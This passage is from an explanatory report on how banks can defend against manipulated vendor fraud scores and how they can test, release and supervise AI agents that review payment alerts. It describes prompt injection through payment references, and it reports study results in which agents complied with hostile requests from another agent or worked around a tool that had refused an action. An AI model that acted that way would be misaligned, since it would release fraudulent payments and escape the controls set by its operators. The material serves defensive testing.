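Suppose 10,000 of the hypothetical bank's daily payments are for 2,000 euros or more, and the bank also sends these to a second scorer. An attacker makes 50 payments of 5,000 euros and lowers the main vendor's scores for them. If the second scorer flags 80% of them, the bank sees 40 payments with one low score and one high score. On a normal day, the scorers might disagree this way on 100 payments, and chance would typically change that number by about 10. A rise to 140 would be noticeable, but the bank can act before the total builds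 up. If it requires a step-up for each payment with conflicting scores and the attacker fails every one, the bank prevents 200,000 euros of the 250,000-euro loss and interrupts about 100 other customers.

The attacker can respond by keeping each payment below the limit. Fifty payments of 1,999 euros would still yield almost 100,000 euros, so the bank should vary the limit or send a random sample of smaller payments to the second scorer.

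A single disagreement between two models is weak evidence of tampering, because models differ a lot even when nobody has tampered with them. From June to October 2026, Ant compared three models by randomly assigning about 28.2 million payments among them. In the first stage of the test on small and medium-sized businesses, the models scored payments without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the best model scored highest included 29.79% of the risky payments, compared with 7.39% for the weakest model. Two models that differ this much would often disagree about the same payment.

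Speed should not be an obstacle to using a second scorer, since a bank can call both at the same time. Ant's model took 47 milliseconds on average to calculate a score, and 99% of scores took no more than about 80 milliseconds, in a system that allows 250 for the whole decision. The bank may already have a second scorer, since Solozobov says large payment processors run a candidate model alongside the current one as standard practice before switching to it. A bank that replaces its own model with a vendor's could also keep the old one running. The old model would probably miss more fraud, but an intruder at the vendor could not change its scores.

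Two vendors can have the same weakness. During the coding error, Equifax also sold some incorrect attributes, which are facts about a borrower that other companies use to calculate scores. The CFPB notes that this may have made those companies' scores wrong too. A lender comparing an Equifax score with one of theirs could have found that the two agreed, even if both were wrong.

Fraud vendors can share suppliers in the same way. Entrust and Socure can both pass on Mastercard's evaluation, so a bank that uses both may be paying twice for the same evaluation. Two vendors might also load the same compromised software package, learn from the same false labels or each give the same payment reference to a language model. If both replies pass through one scoring client, malware in that client can change both. The bank should therefore ask each vendor where its data comes from, and compare their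 scores on a separate machine. A model the bank builds from its own records is likely to have the least in common with a vendor's.

### The bank's own rules

The cheapest check is a fixed rule that works without a second model. A bank could require a step-up for any transfer above 3,000 euros from a new device to a new payee, whatever the score. The hijacked payment of 4,800 euros in the earlier examples would then need a step-up even if someone had changed its score from 82 to 12.

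German banks saw the effects of missing such rules in August 2025, when PayPal's screening of the direct debits it collects from customers' bank accounts failed. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that banks stopped payments worth more than 10 billion euros, according to *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters story carried by Business Recorder. A banking source gave Reuters a much wider range, from hundreds of millions to billions.

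KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026) analyses the incident without naming PayPal. The filters were down from Friday evening to Monday morning, and individual debits of up to several hundred million euros reached the banks. The banks' systems checked mainly for unusual behaviour by individual customers. They lacked adequate rules for a sudden surge from one company, a series of inconsistent payment mandates or an absurd amount in a consumer debit. Most banks also didn't review alerts at weekends, so by KPMG's account the full extent became visible only on Monday evening. Based on what is known so far, KPMG, which sells reviews of fraud systems, attributes the failure to a technical fault.

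The missing rules are simple to write. A bank can cap the number and total value of payments from any one source, set a maximum for each type of payment, and raise an alarm when a supplier that normally refuses some payments starts approving all of them. Somebody has to be on duty to respond, including at weekends.

However, fraudsters can easily learn fixed rules. A fraudster who discovers the 3,000-euro limit will send 2,950 euros, so the rules need some variation and a limit on the total sent over several days.

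### What to do when the score is in doubt

After an alarm, the bank could approve all incoming payments, block them all or apply fallback rules, which are simple rules that it runs itself. The table compares one hour of each option at the hypothetical bank. It uses invented figures for the fallback rules, assuming that they require a step-up for 5% of payments and stop 60% of frauds.

| Choice | Payments interrupted | Frauds that succeed | Loss in euros |
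|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scoring | 1,250 | 8 | 4,200 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 42 | 20,800 |
| Block everything | 41,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback rules alone | 2,100 | 17 | 8,300 |
| Fallback rules, with high scores still counting | At most 3,300 | At most 8 | At most 4,200 |

Approving everything for an hour avoids disturbing customers but lets through about 33 frauds that the score would have stopped, worth about 16,700 euros. This estimate is based on fraudsters' usual behaviour, but an attacker who can make the scoring fail will have payments ready for that hour. Fifty payments of 5,000 euros would add 250,000 euros to the loss.

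Blocking everything stops about 41,700 payments, nearly all of them genuine. During the PayPal incident, banks suspended all of the company's debits, including legitimate ones. Merchants received their money late, and sorting out the affected transactions could take days, according to TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions*. A total block makes sense for a few minutes while staff investigate, or for longer if it covers only one source of payments.

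Fallback rules alone let through twice as much fraud as normal scoring, but they cost only about 4,200 euros an hour more and keep most payments moving. They are the right choice when the bank has no usable score.

When the bank suspects that someone is lowering a few scores, it can keep acting on high scores but stop approving payments because of low ones, which is better than dropping the vendor's scores completely. An attack that steals 250,000 euros a day takes about 10,400 an hour. If the fallback rules stop 60% of it, they save about 6,200 euros an hour, but dropping the scores completely would lose 4,200 of that to ordinary fraud. Continuing to act on high scores avoids this loss but causes more step-ups. This would be the wrong response to an attack that raises scores, because the false blocks would continue.

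Logins and applications need their own fallback rules. The bank can ask for step-up authentication at every login from an unfamiliar device, and let customers who fail it see their balance but not make payments. Most applicants for a new account can wait a day. If an AI agent reviews alerts, the bank should stop it from closing any alert based on the doubtful score.

Software should switch to the fallback automatically when the evidence is strong, such as when the number of flagged payments falls by half for ten minutes or several replies fail the signature check. A person can decide when the evidence is less clear. Switching too readily would cause needless step-up authentication prompts, which customers soon confirm without reading.

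### Responding in order

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), general guidance from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to build incident response into their ordinary management of cyber risk. A bank that has received a false score could take the following steps.

1. Isolate the vendor link. The scoring client stops accepting scores, and the bank also disconnects the vendor's dashboard, its feedback channel and any code it supplies for the login page. The client automatically holds or steps up payments in the meantime.
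2. Preserve evidence. Before anyone restarts or cleans a machine, staff copy its memory, its software, the settings, the requests and the original replies with their signatures. They ask the vendor and any relay to keep their records too.
3. Replace the keys. Working from a clean machine, staff replace the API key, the certificates, the dashboard passwords and every other credential that the affected systems could reach. They then check that the old ones no longer work, because an uncancelled key led to LiteLLM's second compromise.
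4. Switch to the fallback rules. A named person chooses the rules and a time to review them, and warns the teams that handle step-ups and customer calls.
5. Rescore the decisions made during the exposure period.
6. Correct wrongful approvals and blocks.
7. Remove tainted labels from the training data.
8. Restore the service once it meets criteria that the bank set in advance.

The first four steps should take minutes, or at most a few hours, and different people can work on them at the same time. The other four can take months, and the deadlines for notifying supervisors run during that time.

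### Rescoring and correcting past decisions

The exposure period starts at the last moment when the bank can show the scores were right, which may be long before the alarm. A match between the vendor's records and the bank's own is good evidence that nobody changed scores in transit, but it doesn't rule out a corrupted model. If the bank can't establish a start date, it has to choose an early one and accept the extra work.

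To rescore each decision, the bank needs the data as it stood at the time. If it used today's data, a payment might score high only because the customer has since reported it, and the comparison would exaggerate what the original score should have caught. The new scores can come from the vendor's repaired model or from the second scorer. If the hypothetical bank were exposed for 22 days, as long as the Equifax error lasted, it would have to rescore 22 million payments. At the speed of Ant's model, that would take about 12 days on one machine scoring one payment at a time. The bank should therefore start with the largest and most recent payments, where it has the best chance of recovering money.

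When a payment should not have gone through, the bank contacts the customer and asks the receiving bank to freeze any money still in the account. It should also check the customer's account for changes, including any device that was added to the login history because of a false low score. If the bank wrongly blocked a payment, it releases the payment if the customer still wants it, tells the customer what happened and removes the customer from any block list.

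The Equifax error led to a much larger repair. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) set out rules for the affected mortgages. Lenders did not have to reconsider their approvals, but Fannie Mae repriced loans using the corrected scores. If a loan had gone through Fannie Mae's own underwriting software, lenders had 45 days to object to the change. They had until 31 March 2023, more than a year after the error began, to correct the other loans Fannie Mae had bought.

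Those rules could help only people who had received a loan. If a lender had refused an applicant because of a false score, that applicant would not appear in Fannie Mae's records. A bank faces the same problem with fraud scores unless it keeps details of refused payments and abandoned applications for as long as it keeps details of approved ones.

Equifax reimbursed lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' prices, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* (2024). Its agreement with the state required it to keep reimbursing them for requests received by the end of 2024. The consumers' claims have taken longer. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) reports a proposed fund for about 4 million people, with a final hearing on 22 January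 2027, almost five years after the error. Equifax denies wrongdoing.

### Removing tainted labels and restoring the service

Training on payments from the exposure period can make the next version of the model less accurate, because unreported frauds look like genuine payments. The bank should keep "genuine" labels from that period out of training until most fraud reports have arrived, which would take about 135 days if they came in as quickly as at Ant. It should be equally careful with "fraud" labels on blocked payments, because a false high score may have been the only reason for the label.

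The bank should keep confirmed frauds in the training data so that the model can learn what the attack looked like. If the bank has already sent doubtful labels to the vendor, it should ask the vendor to withdraw them and to say whether any model has been trained on them. It should also delete notes that an AI agent saved based on false scores. If the bank leaves out several months of data, the model will learn less about recent changes in customers' behaviour.

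The bank should agree on the criteria for restoring the service before any incident, when nobody is under pressure to reopen. Reasonable criteria are that:

- the vendor or the bank has found the cause and removed it
- staff have replaced all the exposed keys
- 300 high-risk probes in a row have returned scores in the expected range
- the share of flagged payments and the rate of disagreement with the second scorer have been normal for a week, while the bank received scores without relying on them
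- someone outside the team that runs the service has approved the decision

The probes and the normal week cannot replace the first criterion. If 300 probes come back clean, the bank can be 95% confident only that random tampering affects less than 1% of calls, which is 10,000 payments a day at the hypothetical bank. If nobody can find the cause, the bank could again let the vendor's scores block payments and approve small ones, but still require a second score or a step-up for large ones.

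## Testing the whole decision chain before and after release

A scoring vendor, an AI agent and a payment system can each pass their own tests and still release a fraudulent payment once a bank connects them. In the combined attack described earlier, the attacker lowers a payment's score to get it past the bank's limit of 75 and plants text that misleads the agent reviewing it. A tester can check for this by running one fraudulent payment with a true score of 82 in four ways.

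| | Ordinary payment reference | Planted text in the payment reference |
|---|---|---|
| True score of 82 | The code holds the payment | The code holds the payment |
| Score altered to 12 | The agent notices the new account and escalates | The agent accepts the planted explanation and releases the payment |

A team will miss the failure if it tests the agent only with correct scores (the top row) or tests false scores only with ordinary references (the left column).

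The connections between systems can also fail without an attacker. If a vendor starts reporting scores from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 99, the bank's code compares a high-risk score of 0.82 with a threshold of 65 and approves the payment.

Testing the language model alone also doesn't predict how an agent built on it will behave. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) ran the same attacks on the same five models inside three different agent programs. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time in one program and 45% in another.

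### What counts as a failure

The bank should count four outcomes as failures: approving something it should have refused, blocking something genuine, disclosing data to the wrong person, and making a payment that nobody authorised. Testers should look for these in the account records, outgoing messages and tool-call log, because an agent can write a cautious reply after releasing the money, and a strange reply matters much less if the agent took no action.

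Attacks that only partly succeed are still worth recording, because an agent that opens the payment the attacker targeted and then stops may complete the attack on another run. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a test for agents that use websites, separates partial progress from a completed attack.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) is the closest published test to what a bank needs. It simulates a bank with a customer-service agent that has 17 tools and 698 internal policy documents, and a language model plays a dishonest caller. Four agents each passed between 49% and 65% of 107 tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to meet every requirement, which could include giving the right reason for escalating a case, so a failure did not always mean that money moved. Each agent tried each task only once, and only nine tasks were about prompt injection.

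Some of the tasks show why testing one step at a time is not enough. In one, a caller admits that the money in an account is a third party's payroll, then asks for a transfer between accounts with the same owner. The transfer would be fine without the admission, so a test that began with the transfer request would miss the problem.

### Goals, permission and limits

The test plan starts with a short list of attacker goals, such as getting a held payment of 4,800 euros released, getting a chosen merchant blocked or obtaining another customer's phone number. For each goal, the bank names the record it will check to see whether the attack worked.

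Next, someone with authority over the systems gives written permission. It lists the systems and accounts that testers may access, the people who can stop the test, and the events that stop it automatically, such as money leaving the test accounts. For official tests of large banks, the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says contracts should list forbidden actions, including uncontrolled changes to data or programs. A bank also needs its vendor's consent before attacking a scoring API, and the vendor has to keep test events out of its training data.

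The permission should also cover the testers' own use of AI. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 testing firms by CREST, which accredits such firms. Of these firms, 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy let AI run tests on its own, and 92% of respondents thought sending client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval.

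### Planting harmless text

Testers begin by putting a different random word in every untrusted field and searching the agent's logged context for those words. This harmless test can reveal fields that nobody knew the model was reading. Testers then add an instruction with a visible but harmless effect, such as writing a code word in the case note. Finally, they try an attacker's real goals on test accounts, using both instructions and false statements.

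The test data must look real. Pai and Xian renamed accounts with labels like "acct_mule", which would have revealed the answer. They also checked by hand that the simulated caller delivered each attack. A bank needs the same check, because a 140-character payment reference would cut off more than half of a 300-character attack. If the agent then behaves well, the run provides little evidence that it would resist the full attack.

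### False, missing and changed scores

To test its response to false scores safely, the bank replaces the scoring API in its test environment with a small program that returns whatever reply the tester chooses. Everything after that program should be identical to the live system. The program needs its own signing key, which the live system must never accept.

| Reply | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Score changed from 82 to 12 after signing | The client rejects the reply and treats the payment as unscored |
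| A genuine signed reply from another payment, or from that morning | The same |
| A score of 12 with a valid signature, as if someone had corrupted the vendor's model | The client accepts the reply, but a fixed rule or a second scorer triggers a step-up |
| No reply, or one that arrives too late | The fallback rules apply |
| "Unknown", or 0.82 where the client expects 82 | The client holds or steps up the payment and raises an alarm |
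| A new model version whose scores are all ten points lower | An alarm sounds, and the bank reviews its thresholds |

The simulated silence should last at least an hour, because some faults appear only when delayed requests pile up. At least one drill should be on a weekend to test whether anyone responds. Before a planned model change, the bank can ask the vendor to score a month of past payments with both versions, then count how many payments would cross a threshold.

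Testing every combination is impractical. Twenty untrusted fields, the six replies in the table and five attacker goals make 600 combinations, before any repeats. But 120 well-chosen runs can include every pairing of field and reply, field and goal, and reply and goal, which is enough to expose a failure that requires one false score and one planted text.

### Letting testers adapt

Testing with a fixed set of planted texts makes defences look stronger than they are, as the adaptive attacks on published defences showed. Testers should therefore know how the defences work, see the result of each attempt and have a stated budget of time and attempts. The test report should include that budget, because finding no successful attack in two months is much stronger evidence than finding none in two days. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attack and defence techniques both change quickly, so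 texts written a year ago are a weak test of a current agent.

Testers should also continue a test after an action is blocked. When an agent program refused a forbidden action in Han's tests, the model often tried to get the same result another way, for example by writing a file through the command line after the file tool had refused. The bank should keep some attacks secret from its developers, as Pai and Xian did with 43 of their 150 scenarios. Otherwise the developers may fix only the agent's response to the attacks they have seen.

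### Counting lost legitimate work

An agent that escalates every case would pass every attack test but be useless. Each attack therefore needs a matching genuine case, such as a payment of the same size that the customer really did confirm. The bank runs the genuine cases with and without the defences and counts how many more fail with the defences on.

Suppose the defences cause 12 of 300 genuine cases to fail, or 4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 7%. If the agent would otherwise handle 3,000 alerts a day unaided, a 4% failure rate would leave staff with 120 more alerts a day, which would take six hours at three minutes each.

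### Finding out which layer stopped the attack

An attack success rate does not show why the unsuccessful attacks failed. The model may have refused the attacker's instructions, or it may have followed them until ordinary code blocked it. In the second case, the bank may believe it has two working defences when it has only one.

Han separates these cases by recording all traffic between the agent program and its model. In the tests, a hostile agent sent another agent a request that would lead it to install a malicious program and leak files. The 900 runs consisted of three attacks, each tried 20 times on each of 15 pairings of model and agent program.

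| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went through with it, but the agent program blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model fully complied with the attack in 325 runs, and the agent programs blocked only 82 of those, or about a quarter. Results varied widely between pairings of model and agent program. In one pairing, the model complied with one of the attacks in all 20 runs, and the agent program blocked it every time.

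Han tuned the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so the 27% is not an estimate of real risk. An AI judge also sorted the runs, which adds some uncertainty, though it judged each run twice and people settled the 94 that remained unclear. A bank can avoid most of that uncertainty because its own records show whether a payment left the account. It could extend the method by logging whether each attack stopped at the check on the score, the model, the code that checks tool calls, or the human reviewer.

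### How much a clean result proves

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attack with success rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of failing in all n independent tests. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate when no test succeeds. This bound is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If an attack fails in all of 300 independent tests, testers can therefore conclude only that its success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

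If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The last column of the table assumes that fraudsters plant text in 50 held payments a day, as in an earlier example, that each payment is worth 4,800 euros, and that an agent can release them.

| Independent tests, all clean | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate | Average daily loss at that rate, in euros |
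|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | nearly 100% | 24,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 24 |

One success in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the weakness, the count has to restart because the earlier tests were of a different system.

It is hard to make test runs independent. Han found that a model given exactly the same context sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so repeating a test is worthwhile. But running one text ten times provides less information than running ten different texts once each. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per text and r, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. With 30 texts, ten runs each and r = 0.5, the 300 runs count as only about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5.5%.

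Even a perfect sample of test attacks covers only the kinds of attack it contains, and a fraudster will not pick a text at random from the bank's collection. The bank should report the attack success rate from its fixed tests separately from the best attack its adaptive testers found. A single reliable attack should block the release, whatever the average success rate is.

### Releasing a read-only agent and one that can pay

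The same test result can justify releasing one agent but not another. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, makes the general point that the implications of such systems depend on what they can access and the controls around them, as well as on the model's capability.

For a read-only agent that writes summaries for staff, 300 clean tests are a reasonable basis for a first release, because analysts can check a misleading summary against the original records. The tests still have to cover disclosure and phishing, as the bunq case showed. If customers can see the agent's replies, the bank should ask for stronger evidence.

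For an agent that can release payments, 300 clean tests are not enough, because at the 1% limit the bank could lose 2,400 euros a day. Running 3,000 independent tests would help, but few teams can write that many different attacks. It is better to restrict the damage in code and test that code.

To test the code that enforces the rules, testers replace the model with a script that behaves like a completely fooled agent and requests every forbidden action, including a payment from another case, a changed amount, a new payee, and a payment that scores exactly 75. Ordinary code normally gives the same answer every time, so testers can check each rule and its boundary values directly instead of estimating a failure rate. The code should also cap the total the agent can release, say at 5,000 euros a day, to limit the loss through the agent even if every attack succeeds.

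### After release, and when to test again

A bank can release an agent in stages. At first the agent recommends actions but the code doesn't carry them out, and staff compare its recommendations with their own decisions. Then the agent handles a small share of real cases. A staged release measures lost legitimate work well but security poorly, because the early cases may not include any attackers. Testers should therefore keep sending harmless planted text through test accounts in the live system.

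Small changes can invalidate earlier test results. One of Han's agent programs put a warning before messages from other agents, and the chosen attack failed in all 20 runs. When the wording was more neutral, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20. With so few runs, the true success rate with that wording could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, but the change is far too large to be chance.

| Change | What can go wrong | Tests to repeat |
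|---|---|---|
| Model or agent program | Resistance to planted text changes | All attacks and all genuine cases |
| Prompt, including warnings around outside text | The same | The same |
| Tool | The agent gains a way around an existing block | The fooled-agent script and every goal the tool could serve |
| Data source or memory | New text reaches the model; in Han's tests, memory of an earlier attack raised success from 0% to 35% | Random words in every new field, then planted text |
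| Vendor or its model | Scores change in meaning or format | All six replies, and past payments scored by both versions |
| Threshold | The code approves payments that it used to hold | Scores just above and below it, with and without planted text |

The bank should also repeat the tests after an incident and on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, because a vendor can change its model without announcing it.

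### What official tests of banks cover

Several authorities run threat-led penetration tests, in which outside specialists imitate the attackers most likely to threaten a particular bank. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected banks to undergo such a test at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) explains how to run the tests.

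The testers attack live systems, and the bank's defenders do not know about the test. A small control team inside the bank can pause the test if damage seems likely. Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack together. The ECB's guide says the bank should consider including suppliers' systems that support its critical functions. In exceptional cases, several banks can share a test if the supplier agrees, which would suit a scoring vendor that serves many banks.

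Britain's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* bases the scope of an assessment on the firm's important business services. The Bank's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which supplier compromise was among the most frequent scenarios. The weaknesses were often basic, such as passwords in spreadsheets, helpdesks that did not check who was calling, and poor separation between development and live systems. Each could help an attacker reach a scoring client. American banks face much lighter assessments, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

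Neither scheme yet gives much assurance about AI agents. The main text of the ECB's guide does not mention AI, and the CBEST findings discuss it as something firms rely on and attackers use, not as a system to be tested. An agent that supports a critical function could be in scope for either scheme, but a bank that wants its testers to plant text in a payment reference or falsify a score should ask for that scenario. A three-year testing cycle is also far too slow for a system whose prompt may change every week.

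Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England plans to add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience stress test. The plan concerns how firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and disrupted services, not whether a firm's own agent can be fooled.

### Acceptance criteria

The thresholds in this table are starting points for the hypothetical bank, not official limits.

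| Criterion | Read-only agent for staff | Agent that can release payments | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers covered every untrusted field | Required | Required | A list of fields, with logs showing which random words reached the model |
| Clean result in independent attacks | 300 | 3,000, or 300 with a tested daily cap | Every text used, proof of delivery, and account records before and after |
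| Adaptive testers found no reliable attack | Two weeks of work | Six weeks of work | The testers' budget, their best attempts and retests after each fix |
| The code refuses everything a fooled agent requests | Required for data access | Required for data access and payments | Results of the script, including boundary values |
| False, replayed or missing scores do not cause an approval | Required if staff rely on the score | Required | The final decision for each of the six replies |
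| The fallback rules start in time | Within an hour | Within a minute | A timed record of a drill, including one at a weekend |
| Genuine cases that fail because of the defences | Below 5% | Below 5% | Matched cases with and without the defences |
| The tested system is the one in use | Required | Required | Versions of the model, prompt, tools and thresholds on both dates |

A reviewer should also choose a few runs at random and ask the bank to repeat them on the spot. Results may vary if the test involves a model, but a bank that cannot recreate the test at all has probably lost track of which system it tested.

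## What financial supervisors require and what vendor contracts should say

A bank that buys risk scores remains responsible for the decisions it bases on them. Supervisors in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Singapore all apply this principle, but some set much more specific duties than others. American guidance mostly describes good practice and lets each bank decide how to follow it, while EU law lists clauses that technology supplier contracts must contain.

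A supervisor can penalise a bank for breaking a rule, but usually not for departing from guidance alone. Proposals have no effect until an authority adopts them. Press reports of examiners' questions show what supervisors care about, but they do not impose duties on banks.

### American guidance on scoring models

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank suffers losses because it relied on a model. The OCC issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2.

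The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies the same principles to vendors' models as to a bank's own, while accepting that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret. Good practice is to learn how the vendor designed the model, what data it used and how well the model performs, then to keep comparing the model's output with what actually happened. Banks should also look at risks that several models share, such as a common source of data. A bank has this risk if it buys scores from two vendors that both pass on Mastercard's evaluation.

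The guidance covers only part of the decision chain in this table.

| Part of the chain | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| A vendor's conventional scoring model | Yes |
| The bank's own conventional model, used as a second scorer | Yes |
| An agent that reviews alerts | No, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI |
| A fixed fallback rule, such as a step-up for large transfers to new payees | No, because the guidance excludes simple rule-based software |
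| A conventional model that uses a language model's rating as an input | Unclear |

The last row covers the case where planted text lowers a vendor's score without a break-in. The guidance has no test for services that combine a language model with other components. A bank could reasonably apply the guidance to the whole service and test the language model separately, but it first has to find out whether the vendor uses one.

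The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. They add in a footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The bank is therefore responsible for its agent, but the guidance doesn't describe what good control looks like.

Even for conventional models, the guidance is not enforceable, and ignoring it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. In August, the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that defines unsafe or unsound practices and sets standards for "Matters Requiring Attention", which are formal findings by examiners. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran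 sanctions* (2026) describes the rule as a higher bar. Examiners may now find it harder to issue a formal finding when they think a bank monitors its scoring vendor badly.

In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 2 December. A request would only collect comments, and any rule or guidance would come later.

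### What American examiners ask about agents

The closest thing to federal guidance on agents is a framework the OCC (2026) issued to its examiners on 4 November. It covers "super intelligence", the current administration's name for AI, and gives payments and fraud detection as example uses. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway, because it shows what examiners may look for.

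Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what an agent is for, who can start it, what data it can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must step in before deploying it. Examiners may treat the agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. Monitoring may cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance, which matters for an attack on 50 payments out of a million. The framework also mentions outside agents, including customers' agents, that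 use the bank's channels.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use for AI. Many smaller banks may therefore get detailed questions about AI from a state examiner before a federal examiner asks them.

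In routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including identity checks, according to three unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026). Examiners also asked about vendors, subcontractors, human oversight, "kill switches" and plans for failures, but were not yet telling banks what the answers should be. Banks must also show how they would disentangle themselves from a vendor whose system is compromised, according to Quartz (2026).

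Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October supervisors' questions had moved on to whether banks use Chinese-developed models and can control increasingly autonomous systems. All these accounts rest on anonymous sources, so a bank should use them to prepare for an examination and not as a list of requirements. A bank can answer most of the questions with a map of the decision chain, a log of the agent's tool calls and a timed record of a switch to fallback rules.

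### The proposed American guidance on suppliers

Separate guidance covers a bank's dealings with all outside companies. The OCC (2023) published the current version, stating that using third parties does not diminish a bank's responsibilities. On 11 September 2026 the agencies and the supervisor of credit unions proposed to replace it. They have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve is taking comments until the same day on a separate guide for the community banks it supervises.

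Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2023 guidance, in force | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding; departing from it would not alone justify supervisory action |
| List of suppliers | A complete inventory | An inventory "may be useful", and low-risk suppliers can be left off |
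| Closest oversight | Suppliers that support critical activities, including those with a significant effect on customers | Suppliers whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or, with material likelihood, material financial harm |
| Contracts and monitoring | Lists of factors to consider | Broad principles without those lists |
| New vendors | Wording that some read as a warning against them | Other strengths may make up for a short history or limited access |
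| Examiners' attitude | No comparable deference | Examiners consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" |
| Shared work | Less emphasis on new arrangements | Banks can use consortia, standards bodies and outside reviewers |

The proposed change in which suppliers get the closest oversight could affect vendors of fraud scores. Under the 2023 guidance, a scoring API that determines whether customers can pay would almost certainly support a critical activity. Under the proposal, the bank would ask what happens if the relationship is disrupted. An outage is clearly a disruption, but a compromised scorer may not count as one because it still returns scores on time and in the right format. The attack on 50 payments costs the hypothetical bank 250,000 euros a day, which might not count as material harm to a large bank's finances unless it lasted for months. A careful bank would still rate the vendor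 as higher-risk, because false scores could also lead the bank to break rules on unauthorised payments or money laundering.

On the same day, the agencies issued a statement on the supervision of core providers, the companies that run the main account systems of many small banks. Regulators said these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). The statement may help a bank that gets its fraud scores as part of a core provider's package, but it probably won't help one that buys them from a specialist.

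### Binding contract rules in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law and has applied since January 2025. It covers digital and data services that a financial firm buys on a continuing basis, including scoring APIs and rented language models. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties and must keep a register of all its contracts for these services.

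Article 30 of DORA requires every such contract to describe the service, the conditions for subcontracting, the places where the supplier stores and processes data, and the protection of the data's integrity and authenticity. The supplier must help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also contain:

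- measurable performance targets
- notice of developments that could materially affect the service
- tested contingency plans
- cooperation in threat-led tests
- rights of access, inspection and audit
- an exit period during which the supplier keeps providing the service

The bank decides whether a function is critical or important, subject to its supervisor's view. A bank that automatically approves or blocks payments based on a score would find it hard to argue that the scorer does not support a critical or important function.

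DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no specialist fraud-scoring company, although many such companies run their services on those clouds.

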